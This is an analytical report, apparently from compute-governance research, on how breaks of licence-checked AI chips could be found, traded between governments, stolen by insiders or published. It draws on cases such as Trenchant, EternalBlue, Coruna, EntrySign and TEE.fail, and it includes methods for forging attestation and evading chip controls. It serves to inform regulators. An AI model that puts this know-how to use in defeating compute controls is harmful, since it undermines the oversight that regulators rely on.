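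A regulator could overestimate the security of AI chips in the same way. A licence check that survived five years of loosely enforced export rules might be broken within one year of strict enforcement, because attackers would then have a reason to work on it. The regulator would learn more by paying a team to attack the chip and recording how many person-years the team spent.

The price of an unlocking product mostly reflects the cost of making and fitting it. A seller who expects to sell *n* devices at a price *p*, each costing *e* to make and deliver, can afford an identification cost of up to *n*(*p* − *e*). Someone who sells 200,000 modchips at $50 and spends $20 on each could have spent as much as $6 million finding the break. A rival who copies the design can also charge $50 after spending almost nothing on identification, so customers can't tell from the price alone which seller they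 are dealing with.

Headline prices can understate even the cost of exploitation. The Xbox 360 owner in the Tom's Hardware report used his $4 microcontroller to copy the console's memory and program a modchip he had bought in 2017. The $4 therefore left out the modchip, his labour and the years of other people's research behind the method.

The labour needed to unlock each device deters people much less with AI chips than with consoles. If a technician needs three hours at $50 an hour, the job costs $150, which is half the price of a $300 console but less than 0.4 per cent of the price of a $40,000 AI chip. A regulator of AI chips therefore could not rely on soldering to put off most customers, as Microsoft and Nintendo could.

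The risk of damage has the opposite effect. If 2 per cent of jobs ruin the device, the average loss is $6 for the console and $800 for the AI chip, which is more than five times the technician's wages. A tamper-proof enclosure like the one Petrie and colleagues propose could make ruined chips the main cost of an attack. If it destroyed half the chips that people tried to open, the average loss would be $20,000 per attempt, or one ruined chip for every chip unlocked.

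Millions of console owners would each gain a few hundred dollars from free games, but they cannot easily pool their money to pay for research, so they wait for a hobbyist or a firm like Team Xecuter. A state with 50,000 restricted AI chips could pay for the whole search for a break itself and would not need to recover the cost from sales.

After a firmware break, a manufacturer can still deny online services to devices that haven't been updated, as Sony does with the PlayStation 5. Barr (2026) reports in *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End* that the first big jailbreak arrived in September 2026, nearly six years after launch, and worked on practically any console running a wide range of firmware versions. Sony responded with updates that owners must install to play online, but those who prefer free games can stay offline with the old firmware. An AI company that needs a regulator's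 approval would similarly have a reason to update, while a smuggler could keep the old firmware unless his chips needed a fresh licence to keep working.

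## Sharing of exploits between governments

A government can also share a break with a friendly government without going through a broker. What the partner can then do depends on what it receives. A partner that learns the method can use it on every chip with the same flaw, adapt it to new models and teach it to others. A finished tool, such as a modified firmware file, is easier to use, but a partner with less skilled engineers may be unable to repair it after an update. The government can also keep the break and share only the results, such as intercepted messages or, if it has unlocked AI chips, a trained model or rented computing time. Or it can unlock the partner's chips itself and send them back.

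A state that shares only the results of a break keeps control of the break itself. Its partner cannot use the break carelessly or resell it, and has to come back for more results. The state can also leave out anything that would reveal how it got them.

Agencies guard their methods even from other parts of the same government. In *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, Uren (2025) argues that the NSA will not want to give its exploits to agencies that might risk them on less important operations. The FBI, for example, usually wants evidence for one case and may have to defend its methods in court, which could expose an exploit that the NSA hoped to use for years.

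### Cooperation among allies

Governments can avoid some of this difficulty by buying from the same contractor, such as Trenchant. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* says that select allies could buy the exploit components Peter Williams stole from Trenchant. iTnews' *Australian chief at US defence contractor L3Harris sold exploits to Russia* identifies these allies as the other members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Unnamed sources quoted in The Nightly's *Peter Williams* claim that Australia and other members regularly use Trenchant. The Justice Department's statement is good evidence that allies could buy these exploits, but we do not know which allies bought which ones.

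The CIA files that WikiLeaks published in 2017 as Vault 7 describe more direct sharing. According to The Intercept (2017), they indicate that the CIA got some of its exploits through the FBI, the NSA and Britain's GCHQ. Vice's *WikiLeaks just dumped a cache of information on alleged CIA hacking tools* gives the example of Earth/Eve, an iPhone exploit that the NSA allegedly bought and shared with the CIA, and that GCHQ also worked on. This seems inconsistent with Uren's account of an NSA reluctant to share, though an agency may guard an exploit it bought less closely than one it developed.

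Fortune's *What WikiLeaks CIA hacking dump reveals about your privacy* (2017) reports that WikiLeaks also described a joint US-British project, called Weeping Angel, to take over Samsung televisions. The security company Bishop Fox quotes a passage that names MI5 as the British partner. The CIA declined at the time to say whether the files were genuine, but Truthdig's *WikiLeaks Publishes Thousands of Documents on Alleged CIA Hacking Techniques* notes WikiLeaks' long record of publishing authentic material. The files are fairly strong evidence that the agencies exchanged exploits, but weaker evidence about the terms, because a list of suppliers does not show what they got in return.

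The United States and Israel reportedly built the Stuxnet weapon together. Redmondmag's *Stuxnet Reportedly Sourced* (2012) summarises an account in which the NSA worked with Israel's Unit 8200. In that account, Israel had detailed intelligence about the Natanz plant, and the United States wanted to show Israel the operation's progress so that Israel would not attack Iran first. A government that holds a chip break might likewise share it to stop an impatient partner from trying a cruder attack that would alert the manufacturer.

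A programming error then let the worm escape from Natanz, and researchers found it in 2010. ProPublica reports that some US officials blamed Israel, though it is unclear who made the mistake. If one partner in a joint project makes an error, both can lose the exploit.

This account comes from David Sanger of the New York Times, who interviewed current and former officials from the United States, Europe and Israel over 18 months. None would let him use their names, according to Network Computing. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) also quotes a Washington Post report in which officials attributed the worm to the United States and Israel. Their joint work is therefore well supported, but the two newspapers may have spoken to some of the same people, and who did what is less certain.

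### China's reporting rule

Since September 2021, Chinese law has required suppliers to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products* (2021), a summary by the law firm Garrigues, says that the rule covers hardware as well as software and that suppliers who break it face fines of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000).

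Cary and Del Rosso's *Sleight of hand* (2023) traces where the reports go. The ministry must pass them to the police ministry and to China's national computer emergency centre. That centre's partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the main civilian intelligence service. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) concludes that the MSS conducts espionage with vulnerabilities submitted to the government.

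The MSS also runs its own vulnerability database, which 151 companies supplied in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership requirements that these companies must together provide at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, including at least 141 critical ones. These figures are not counts of actual submissions.

It is harder to tell whether the 2021 rule has led to more attacks. Microsoft thought in 2022 that the rule had probably increased Chinese groups' use of zero-days. But Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* counts twelve zero-days used by Chinese groups in 2023 and only five in 2024. It suggests that China may be saving more of them for a crisis, but notes that outsiders may have missed some.

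The rule could give China a break of a governed chip without China having to look for one. Cary and Del Rosso say that the rule applies to companies doing business in China, and that a handful of foreign firms already report flaws in their own industrial products. If the authorities treat AI accelerators the same way, a manufacturer that sells them in China and finds a flaw in its own licence check would have to report it within two days, probably before it had a fix. A large chip company would not worry about a $70,000 fine, but it might comply to avoid losing the Chinese market.

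### The Exchange attacks

In early 2021 at least six hacking groups had the same zero-day exploits for Microsoft Exchange, which many organisations use to run their email. The dates below come mostly from ESET's *Exchange servers under siege* (2021), but the date of Microsoft's warning comes from SentinelOne's *China's Covert Capabilities*.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January | First known attack, later attributed to a group called Hafnium |
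| 5 January | The Taiwanese researcher Orange Tsai reports the flaws to Microsoft |
| 23 February | Microsoft sends sample attack code to selected security companies |
| 28 February | A second group, Tick, uses the exploits |
| 1 March | LuckyMouse, Calypso and an unidentified group follow |
| 2 March | The Winnti Group follows, hours before Microsoft releases the fix |
| 3 to 5 March | Many more groups attack, including one that mines cryptocurrency |

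Five new groups almost certainly did not find the flaws independently within three days. At the rate Ablon and Bogart measured, outsiders would find and disclose only about 0.03 per cent of a private group's vulnerabilities in that time. Secret discoveries may be more common than public ones, but even if each group had a 3 per cent chance, all five would succeed independently only about once in 40 million tries. An expert quoted in Packet Storm's *Vexing Mystery Surrounds 0 Day Attacks On Exchange Servers* calls independent discovery "beyond unlikely".

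Independent discovery is more believable for Hafnium, since only Hafnium and Orange Tsai would have had to find the same flaws at about the same time. SentinelOne also considers theft from Microsoft or from Orange Tsai. But if the date of the first attack is right, Hafnium had the exploits two days before Microsoft received the report, so a thief would have had to take them from Orange Tsai.

A leak of Microsoft's warning would explain why the other groups all started within a week of it. A common supplier is also plausible. Recorded Future (2023) thinks Chinese state groups share exploits and malware partly because they get them from the same developers. ESET gives the example of ShadowPad, a tool for controlling compromised computers. Only the Winnti Group used it until the end of 2019, but at least five other groups used it by March 2021. A supplier who learned that a fix was coming would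 have had little reason to keep the Exchange exploits scarce, because the fix would soon remove much of their value.

The Chinese government may have distributed the exploits deliberately for the same reason. A US indictment released in July 2025 alleges that two Hafnium hackers worked under the direction of the MSS's Shanghai bureau, and SentinelOne mentions another indictment alleging that a different MSS office gave malware to its contractors. These allegations make deliberate distribution plausible, but they do not show that the bureau supplied the other five groups. Either a leak or deliberate distribution would produce these dates, and SentinelOne says it is still unclear how the exploits spread.

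SentinelOne describes the groups in the second wave as Chinese, so the case is evidence of how an exploit can spread within one country, not between governments. With governed chips, handing out an exploit just before a fix is released could do more lasting damage, because owners could refuse the fix if it were optional.

### When to share a break

Suppose that one state has broken a governed chip and a partner owns many chips of the same design. The holder can stay silent, share the method for a payment, or unlock some of the partner's chips for a smaller fee. If it shares the method, the partner can either guard it or pass it on to a third party. The holder loses 100 if the regulator discovers the break. The other figures, also invented, are on the same scale:

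- The method is worth 60 to the partner, which pays 30 for it in money or favours. The unlocking service covers half as many chips, so it is worth 30 and costs 15.
- The added risk of discovery is 20 per cent if the partner guards the method, 60 per cent if it passes the method on, and 5 per cent for the service.
- The holder's strategic gain, *s*, is what it gains from a stronger partner and weaker chip controls, minus what it loses because the partner catches up in computing power. The service brings half of *s*.

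If the partner guards the method, sharing it gives the holder a payoff of *s* + 30 − 20, or *s* + 10. The service gives *s*/2 + 15 − 5, or *s*/2 + 10. The table shows the holder's payoff with three kinds of partner.

| Holder's choice | Close ally (*s* = 20) | Wary partner (*s* = −10) | Rival (*s* = −40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the method, and the partner guards it | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| Share the method, and the partner passes it on | −10 | −40 | −70 |
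| Unlock the partner's chips for a fee | 20 | 5 | −10 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The holder does best to share the method with a trustworthy ally, sell the service to the wary partner and tell the rival nothing. More generally, if the partner will guard the method, the holder does best to share it when *s* is above zero, sell the service when *s* is between −20 and zero, and otherwise tell the partner nothing.

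The partner also has a reason to be careful, because it loses its own 60 if the regulator discovers the break. It gains 18 if it guards the method. If it passes the method on, it loses 6 before counting the third party's payment, so an offer above 24 would tempt it. If the holder expects such an offer, it should sell only the service, even to a close ally. The holder could threaten to withhold future breaks from a partner that resells, but resale is hard to prove.

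The holder's better choice depends heavily on how much it would lose from discovery. If the flaw is in the boot ROM and nobody inspects the holder's data centres, the regulator may be able to do little about it. Suppose the holder loses only 20 from discovery. Sharing the method with the wary partner then brings 16, compared with 9 for the service, so the holder should share it.

The holder could also rent out computing time on its own unlocked chips. The partner would then have no altered chip to examine, but the holder would give up capacity it may want for itself.

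### Whether opponents of US export controls would pool a break

China, Russia and other states that face US export controls would all benefit if governed chips lost their restrictions, so they might share any break they found. This is conjecture, because there is no direct public evidence of two governments sharing a break of an AI chip.

The best argument that these states would share exploits is that being discovered might do them little harm. A state that runs smuggled chips in closed data centres has no good standing with the regulator to lose, and sharing is then the better choice in the game. Some channels also exist already. Operation Zero resells exploits outside NATO, and China's computer emergency centre has agreements with 31 countries to respond to incidents together, though Cary and Del Rosso could not establish whether these agreements involve exchanging vulnerabilities. Uren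 reports that in October 2025 Russian lawmakers were working on a vulnerability reporting rule like China's, which could give Russia more to trade.

The case against pooling seems stronger. These states compete with one another, and the one with the most restricted chips would give up the largest lead in computing power by sharing a break. A state that makes its own AI chips might prefer to sell those rather than share a break. Recorded Future says that China's rule forbids disclosing vulnerabilities to foreign entities, so Chinese researchers could not legally share a break abroad on their own, although the government could decide to.

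An exploit-sharing pool of several states is also harder to keep secret than a deal between two. If each of four partners adds an independent 20 per cent risk of discovery, the total risk is 59 per cent. Any member could supply the break to the next customer, so the original holder would soon struggle to charge for it.

Stuxnet is a poor precedent for a pool of exploits shared between governments, because it involved only two close partners with the same target, and each had something the other needed. Signs that opponents of export controls share exploits can also be misleading. For example, the hacker magazine Phrack attributed the workstation whose user relied heavily on AI services to Kimsuky, a North Korean group. The workstation's exploit tools matched those of a group linked to China, which might have suggested that the two countries shared them. But TrendAI thinks the user was more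 likely a China-aligned hacker imitating North Korean methods.

A state that had broken the chips' security would be more likely to unlock chips for one or two partners, or rent them computing time, than to give the method to a whole bloc. This could change if a compulsory update were about to fix the flaw, because the state would have much less to lose by sharing the method widely.

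## Theft and leaks from government suppliers and agencies

A government can lose an exploit that it never sold or shared. An employee or contractor may take a copy, or hackers may break into the agency or one of its suppliers. The target of an attack may also record the hostile code as it arrives and work out what it does.

A target exposed Operation Triangulation, the four-year attack on iPhones that defeated a hardware memory protection, by capturing it. According to Kaspersky's *Coruna*, the company noticed suspicious traffic from iPhones on its own office Wi-Fi, investigated for more than six months and reported its findings to Apple, which fixed the flaws. A target can also keep the tools it captures and use them itself. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used its own versions of NSA tools in March 2016, about a year before those tools became public.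 Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them from traffic it recorded during an NSA attack.

An owner who breaks only his own chips has no target who could capture the break. Someone could still recover altered firmware from a chip that he resells or sends away for repair, or that customs officers seize. Insiders or outsiders could also steal the break, and insiders may be a bigger problem than they are in espionage. A few specialists can run an exploit against foreign phones, but unlocking 50,000 AI chips may involve the staff of several data centres, or a workshop full of technicians if the break is physical.

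If each of *n* people with access has an independent chance *q* of leaking the break in any year, the chance that it leaks within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿᵗ.

Suppose *q*, the chance that a person who knows the break leaks it in a given year, is 0.1 per cent (an invented figure). Over ten years, the chance of a leak is 5 per cent if five people know the break, 39 per cent if 50 do and 99 per cent if 500 do. A state could reduce the risk by giving most of its technicians a sealed tool that applies the break without showing them how it works.

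### Insiders at Trenchant and the CIA

Peter Williams, the executive who sold Trenchant's tools to the Russian broker Operation Zero, is the best-documented insider. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* states that he stole eight exploit components over three years from Trenchant, which belongs to the defence contractor L3Harris. A court in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026, the day the United States sanctioned the broker.

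Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. This protects against outside hackers, but Williams had administrator access and could see the network's activity logs. Zero Day reports that he copied the code to a portable drive in Washington and Sydney, moved it to his own computer and removed anything that identified him or his employer. He made his first sale in April 2022, under the name John Taylor, for about $240,000.

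The FBI warned Trenchant in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company put Williams in charge of its internal investigation. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* describes how a developer who worked for Williams then lost his job under suspicion of the theft. Williams sold the eighth component for $500,000 in June 2025, days before he met FBI agents about the case, and confessed in August. He had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years of the thefts, so high pay does not reliably prevent insider theft.

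Williams received roughly $1.3 million in upfront payments, which the court ordered him to forfeit. The other figure often quoted from the case, $35 million, is the loss to his employer that he admitted in his plea agreement, but it began as his own guess. He told the FBI he thought two of the eight components were worth about that much, and prosecutors then asked for the same amount in restitution. The companies gave the court sealed evidence of their losses, and Zero Day reports that the judge set restitution at $10 million.

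The sums could differ widely even if both were accurate, because Trenchant could have sold the same exploit to several agencies for years, while Williams sold each component once, to a buyer who did not know how long it would work. Neither sum measures what Trenchant spent on finding the exploits, or the harm to anyone Operation Zero's customers attacked.

The CIA lost far more material to one of its own programmers, Joshua Schulte, who copied a large part of the agency's hacking files in April 2016. WikiLeaks began publishing them as Vault 7 in March 2017 but held back the working code of most of the tools, which probably explains why no mass attack followed. In 2024 a court sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes.

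The CIA learned of the theft 11 months later, when WikiLeaks announced it. The agency's internal task force found that the system holding the files did not monitor user activity. It concluded that the CIA might never have noticed the theft if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state and nobody had published them.

In a July 2026 lawsuit, Magnet Forensics, a Canadian company whose tools unlock phones for the police, accuses a former contractor of passing a secret flaw in Apple's A12 and A13 chips to Paradigm Shift, which published a boot ROM exploit for those chips in June. *Фірма, що займається хакерством iPhone, звинувачує колишнього працівника за крадіжку секретів* (Сизов, 2026) reports Magnet's claim that the contractor had worked on the flaw for months while he was there. These are allegations, and Paradigm Shift's researchers might have found the flaw independently. But Magnet's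 claim that it was already using the flaw for its customers supports IntoMobile's suspicion that phone-unlocking companies had such techniques before the public did.

### The Shadow Brokers and EternalBlue

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had stolen hacking tools from the NSA and offered to auction them. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or whether an insider helped it. The latest dates on the first files it released are from 2013, so the theft may have happened up to three years before the announcement.

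The most damaging tool was EternalBlue, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files between computers. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used it for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, eight months after their first announcement. On 12 May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. NotPetya, a more destructive attack, followed in June.

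The NSA's warning gave Windows users two months to install a fix before WannaCry, though many did not. A state whose break of governed chips was stolen or leaked would find it harder to give such a warning. A fix would end the state's own use of the break, and if the state had been using the break to cheat on a treaty, the warning might reveal the cheating. The state could reduce that risk by sending the warning anonymously. But if the flaw were in the boot ROM, the manufacturer could fix only new chips, so the state would have less reason to warn anyone.

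### Coruna

In 2025 an advanced set of iPhone exploits passed through at least three groups. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes the kit, whose 23 exploits form five complete attack chains and cover iPhone software released between September 2019 and December 2023. In February 2025 Google caught part of it in an attack by a customer of an unnamed surveillance company. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group, which Google calls UNC6353, used the kit against visitors to compromised Ukrainian websites. At the end of the year criminals operating from China put it on fake financial websites, where it searched victims' phones for cryptocurrency wallets.

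iVerify estimated that the attack affected at least 42,000 devices, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack*. The kit did not work on up-to-date phones. Even the attack in February 2025 used a browser flaw that Apple had fixed 13 months earlier.

Google's sequence is well supported because its researchers saw identical code each time, but the kit's origin is less certain. Kaspersky found that one of Coruna's five kernel exploits, which take over the core of the phone's operating system, is an updated version of the one in Operation Triangulation. The five exploits share source code, and the developers wrote two of them after Kaspersky had exposed that operation. Kaspersky (2026) is confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits for Coruna and Operation Triangulation.

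The Russian government has blamed the United States for Operation Triangulation, and the NSA declined to comment. iVerify says it has some evidence that Coruna is a leaked US government framework. Its co-founder Rocky Cole points to the quality of the code and comments that remind him of jokes among American defence programmers. This evidence is much weaker than Kaspersky's comparison of the code. English-speaking programmers also work for private contractors, and a contractor might have sold the same framework to an agency and a surveillance company, in which case the first transfer would have been a sale rather than a leak.

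It is not known how the kit reached the Russian and Chinese groups. Google suggests a second-hand market. The groups could also have captured the kit while others were using it, since Kaspersky was able to download and decrypt all the components from websites that were still running. However, the criminals once deployed a debug version by mistake, with the developers' internal names still in it. A target would not normally receive that version, so the criminals probably got the kit from someone closer to its developers, unless an earlier user had made the same mistake. Prosecutors have never said which products Williams's tools attacked, and the public record does not connect those tools with Coruna.

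### DarkSword

DarkSword spread faster, and did so while some of its exploits still worked on current phones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that the kit used six vulnerabilities and attacked iPhone software released in 2025. Google first saw it in early November 2025, when an unidentified group used it against people in Saudi Arabia. Later that month it appeared in Turkey in an attack linked to PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company, and in January 2026 a different PARS Defense customer used it in Malaysia. By December 2025, UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna, was also using DarkSword to attack Ukrainians.

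The evidence fits a developer or broker who supplied the kit to several customers at different times, and these groups do not seem to have copied it from one another's attacks. The versions used in Saudi Arabia and Turkey both came to support iOS 18.7, but UNC6353's version supported only 18.4 to 18.6, although Google saw it later, so UNC6353 probably had an older copy. In November, the group in Saudi Arabia added code that did not account for iOS 18.7, which Apple had released in September, and Google infers that someone had written this code months earlier. Each group also installed different spyware after the exploit worked. UNC6353 may have bought both kits from the same source.

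Like these groups, someone who buys a break of a governed chip could keep the exploit and replace the code that runs after it. One buyer might use it to remove a limit on computation, and another to forge location reports.

### How long escape takes

The delays range from weeks to years, partly because they do not all measure the same thing.

| Case | Starting point | Later event | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
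| EternalBlue | NSA begins using it, by 2012 | WannaCry, May 2017 | Five years or more |
| Vault 7 | Schulte copies the files, April 2016 | WikiLeaks begins publishing, March 2017 | 11 months, with no known mass attack |
| Trenchant's code | Williams's first sale, April 2022 | FBI warns that a foreign broker has company code, October 2024 | Up to 30 months |
| Triangulation's kernel exploit | Kaspersky discovers it, 2023 | Criminals use an updated version, end of 2025 | Two to three years |
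| Coruna | Surveillance customer, February 2025 | Suspected Russian spies, summer 2025; criminals, end of 2025 | About 5 months; about 10 months |
| DarkSword | Attack in Saudi Arabia, early November 2025 | PARS Defense, late November; suspected Russian spies, by December | Weeks |

Most of the starting dates are when somebody first noticed. Coruna includes exploits for software from 2019, so its developers may have been using it for years before Google saw it, and the true delay before criminals got it may be much longer than ten months. But if criminals had the kit for months before anyone caught them, it escaped sooner than the table suggests.

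These cases show that exploits escape from well-funded and secretive organisations, but not how often. To work out the rate, we would need to know how many exploits such organisations hold and what share of escapes becomes public. Suppose they hold 2,000 exploits over a decade and ten escapes become public. If those ten are half of all escapes, 20 exploits escaped, or 1 per cent. If they are only one in 20, 200 escaped, or 10 per cent.

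The escapes that come to light are also unrepresentative. Criminals who attack thousands of phones through public websites are easy to catch, but a foreign agency that steals an exploit and uses it twice a year may never be caught. *Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that ordinary thieves now cause three quarters of iPhone spyware infections. Even if that is right, one thief's kit can cause thousands of infections, so the figure does not show that most escaped exploits end up with thieves.

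Stolen or leaked breaks of governed chips would be even harder to notice. Google and Kaspersky found these kits because someone used them against other people's phones. An owner who unlocks his own chips with a stolen break has no victim to raise the alarm, so a regulator would have to rely on informants, offers for sale, seized chips or inspections.

### Signing keys and design files

A thief can also defeat governed chips by stealing from the manufacturer or the regulator, rather than stealing a finished exploit. The manufacturer's most valuable secret is probably the private key that signs its firmware. A thief could remove the licence check from the firmware and sign the altered version with the stolen key, and every chip that trusted the key would accept it as genuine.

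In 2023 a ransomware gang published files stolen from the Taiwanese computer manufacturer MSI. The security company Binarly found that they included private keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks the first firmware a computer runs when it starts, and that the keys affected 116 MSI products. Computers with Boot Guard contain a permanent fingerprint of the matching public key, so MSI could not replace the key in machines it had already sold. A chip designer can avoid this problem by building in several public keys and a way to retire each one, though the update retiring a stolen key would have to be compulsory.

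Attestation keys carry a different risk. If each chip has its own key, extracting keys in a laboratory is slow, but if the factory keeps a copy of every key, a thief could take them all at once. The Intercept reported in 2015, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that British and American agencies had hacked Gemalto, a leading maker of SIM cards, and collected cards' secret keys in bulk. Gemalto said the agencies had probably attacked it but disputed that they had taken keys on a large scale. Governed chips could generate their own keys and never reveal the private half. The manufacturer would then need to protect only the key it uses to vouch for each chip. A thief with that key could make an ordinary computer pass as a governed chip, but the regulator could detect this by checking the chip's identity against a list of those the factory had made.

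In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge credentials and read US officials' email. That key is a close parallel to the one that signs chips' operating licences. Microsoft has never established how the hackers got the key, and the State Department discovered the intrusion by examining its own logs. A regulator could similarly look for forgeries by comparing the licences that chips present with those it has issued. This would work only for chips that report to the regulator, and an owner with forged licences might keep his chips offline.

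Stolen design files can make a break cheaper to find, though they do not unlock anything by themselves. In the earlier example, where a break cost $1 million on average, files that halved the cost of a search and doubled its chance of success would cut the average to $250,000. Such thefts do happen, as when LAPSUS$ stole source code from Nvidia. A manufacturer's private list of unfixed flaws would be worth even more, because the manufacturer has already paid to find them. Reuters reported in 2017 that hackers had broken into Microsoft's list in 2013.

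A state can find a break, buy one, or pay someone to steal it, whichever is cheapest. A chip design that would cost $50 million to break offers little protection if the state can buy the signing key from an employee for $2 million. The manufacturer can make this harder by splitting the key among five people, so that signing anything requires at least three of them. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of taking a bribe, the chance that at least three would is about one in 100,000. Design files are much harder to protect in this way, because engineers have to read them to do their work.

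## Public release of hardware breaks

Publishing a break gives it to everyone, including the people who can respond to it, whereas a sale or theft usually gives it to one more party without the manufacturer or the regulator finding out. The damage from publication depends on how much the finder releases, whom they tell first, and whether the owners of the affected chips want them repaired.

### Four forms of disclosure

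Someone who finds a flaw can report it privately to the manufacturer and say nothing in public. In coordinated publication, they report the flaw, wait for the manufacturer to prepare a fix, and then publish. They can also publish immediately, without warning anyone. Or, if they want the control to stop working, they can release a finished tool, timed so that a fix comes too late.

| Form | Attackers learn | The manufacturer learns | The regulator learns |
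|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | Nothing, unless the report or the fix leaks | The flaw, with time to fix it | Nothing, unless someone passes the report on |
| Coordinated publication | The flaw, once a fix exists | The flaw, with a deadline | Which chips to distrust and which update to demand |
| Immediate publication | The flaw before any fix, but perhaps not a finished tool | The same, at the same time | That reports from these chips may be false |
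| Release to destroy the control | A tool that takes little skill to use | The same, at the same time | The same, when many owners may already be using the tool |

For most software, the safest way to disclose a flaw is to report it privately. But a private report can leave a regulator relying on chips that the manufacturer knows are broken, because the manufacturer might keep quiet to protect its sales. A licensing law could require manufacturers to pass such reports on to the government, as China's reporting rule does.

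Immediate publication may reveal little more than the break's existence. On 31 March 2026 a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies posted that he had extracted a "global" key from Intel's Gemini Lake platform. This key protects the individual SGX keys of the platform's processors. Intel (2026) replied eight days later that the problem affected only Gemini Lake and a later version of it, and that it would update its attestation service for those processors.

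A state that cannot legally buy governed chips might publish a break to make the control useless. It would lose any advantage of secrecy, but everyone who buys chips from its smugglers could use the break at once.

### checkm8

On 27 September 2019 a researcher who calls himself axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for the boot ROM of Apple's A5 to A11 chips. According to MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak on iPhone 4S* (2019), it worked on hundreds of millions of devices, including every iPhone from the 4S to the X. Packt Hub noted that the only remedy was a recall or mass replacement. The newer A12 chip did not have the flaw.

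The finder of the checkm8 exploit had worked on it all year, according to MacSurfer's *New Checkm8 jailbreak released for all iOS devices*. Nine months of a specialist's time at $200,000 a year would cost $150,000, but after publication everyone else could get the exploit for free.

In an Ars Technica interview that Zeus News reproduces, axi0mX explained why ordinary phone users had little to fear. An attacker had to connect a cable to the phone and repeat the exploit after every restart, and still could not defeat the Secure Enclave. The exploit was not a finished jailbreak. An expert quoted in *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* (Schneier, 2019) expected security researchers to benefit most.

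Most of these limits would not reassure a regulator of AI chips, because a data centre's owner has physical access to the chips, can run a program at every restart and can hire engineers to finish the tool. Only a separate security processor, like the Secure Enclave, might still stop the owner.

According to axi0mX, checkm8 would quickly reveal the passcode on the older iPhone 5c, which lacked a Secure Enclave. The FBI had reportedly paid $900,000 to get into one such phone three and a half years earlier.

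### EntrySign

EntrySign is a flaw in how AMD's Zen processors check updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor works. Google researchers found that AMD had used an unsuitable function for this check. The function relied on a key shared by many processors, so anyone who learned the key from one could forge updates for the others. AMD had also copied the key from an example in a public standards document. This let someone with administrator access to a server load their own microcode and undermine SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for customers' virtual machines.

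Google released the details of a flaw in AMD's microcode signature verification in stages. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post by a security developer, reproduces Google's advisory. Google told AMD about the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December. Google disclosed the flaw publicly on 3 February 2025 with a deliberately harmless demonstration, which made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4 but marked the result as invalid so that properly written software would ignore it. Google released the full explanation and tools on 5 March, as Solar Designer reported the next day.

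The secret got out before February because AMD had to distribute the fix through computer makers, and in January an Asus web page mentioned it. TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability* reports that a Google researcher drew attention to the page on 21 January and that Asus then took it down. People were already discussing how to extract the new microcode. A manufacturer of governed chips would also struggle to keep a flaw secret while distributing a fix, because anyone who receives the fix can compare it with the old version and look for the flaw.

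AMD later added its Zen 5 processors to the list, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability*. The repair was still incomplete in April 2026, 14 months after disclosure. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a full fix requires new start-up firmware (BIOS) from each computer's manufacturer, not just an operating system update. A machine without this firmware cannot load AMD's newest microcode, so it also misses later fixes, but it still computes, which is all an owner trying to escape a licence would want.

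### TEE.fail

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company published TEE.fail, a physical attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs). TEEs are protected areas of a computer that even its administrator should not be able to read. Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create them, and cloud customers rely on attestation to check that their work is running inside one.

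The attacker needs physical access to the server, plus a device that records the traffic between its processor and memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000 in *TEE.fail*, a summary of the work presented in 2026. Earlier research had cited about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and could then sign false attestation reports for any computer.

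Researchers undermined Nvidia's confidential computing without breaking its chip. They presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass the check while running AI work without any protection. A governed chip could have the same weakness if its reports were not firmly tied to the machine doing the work. An operator could then use one compliant chip's reports to make computation done elsewhere appear compliant.

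In response to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed which processors the researchers had attacked, but said it had never meant its protections to stop this type of physical attack. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. Intel had told the researchers that new microcode could not change how existing processors encrypt memory. Intel's position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the company running the data centre, but it does not help a regulator who wants to check the person with physical access.

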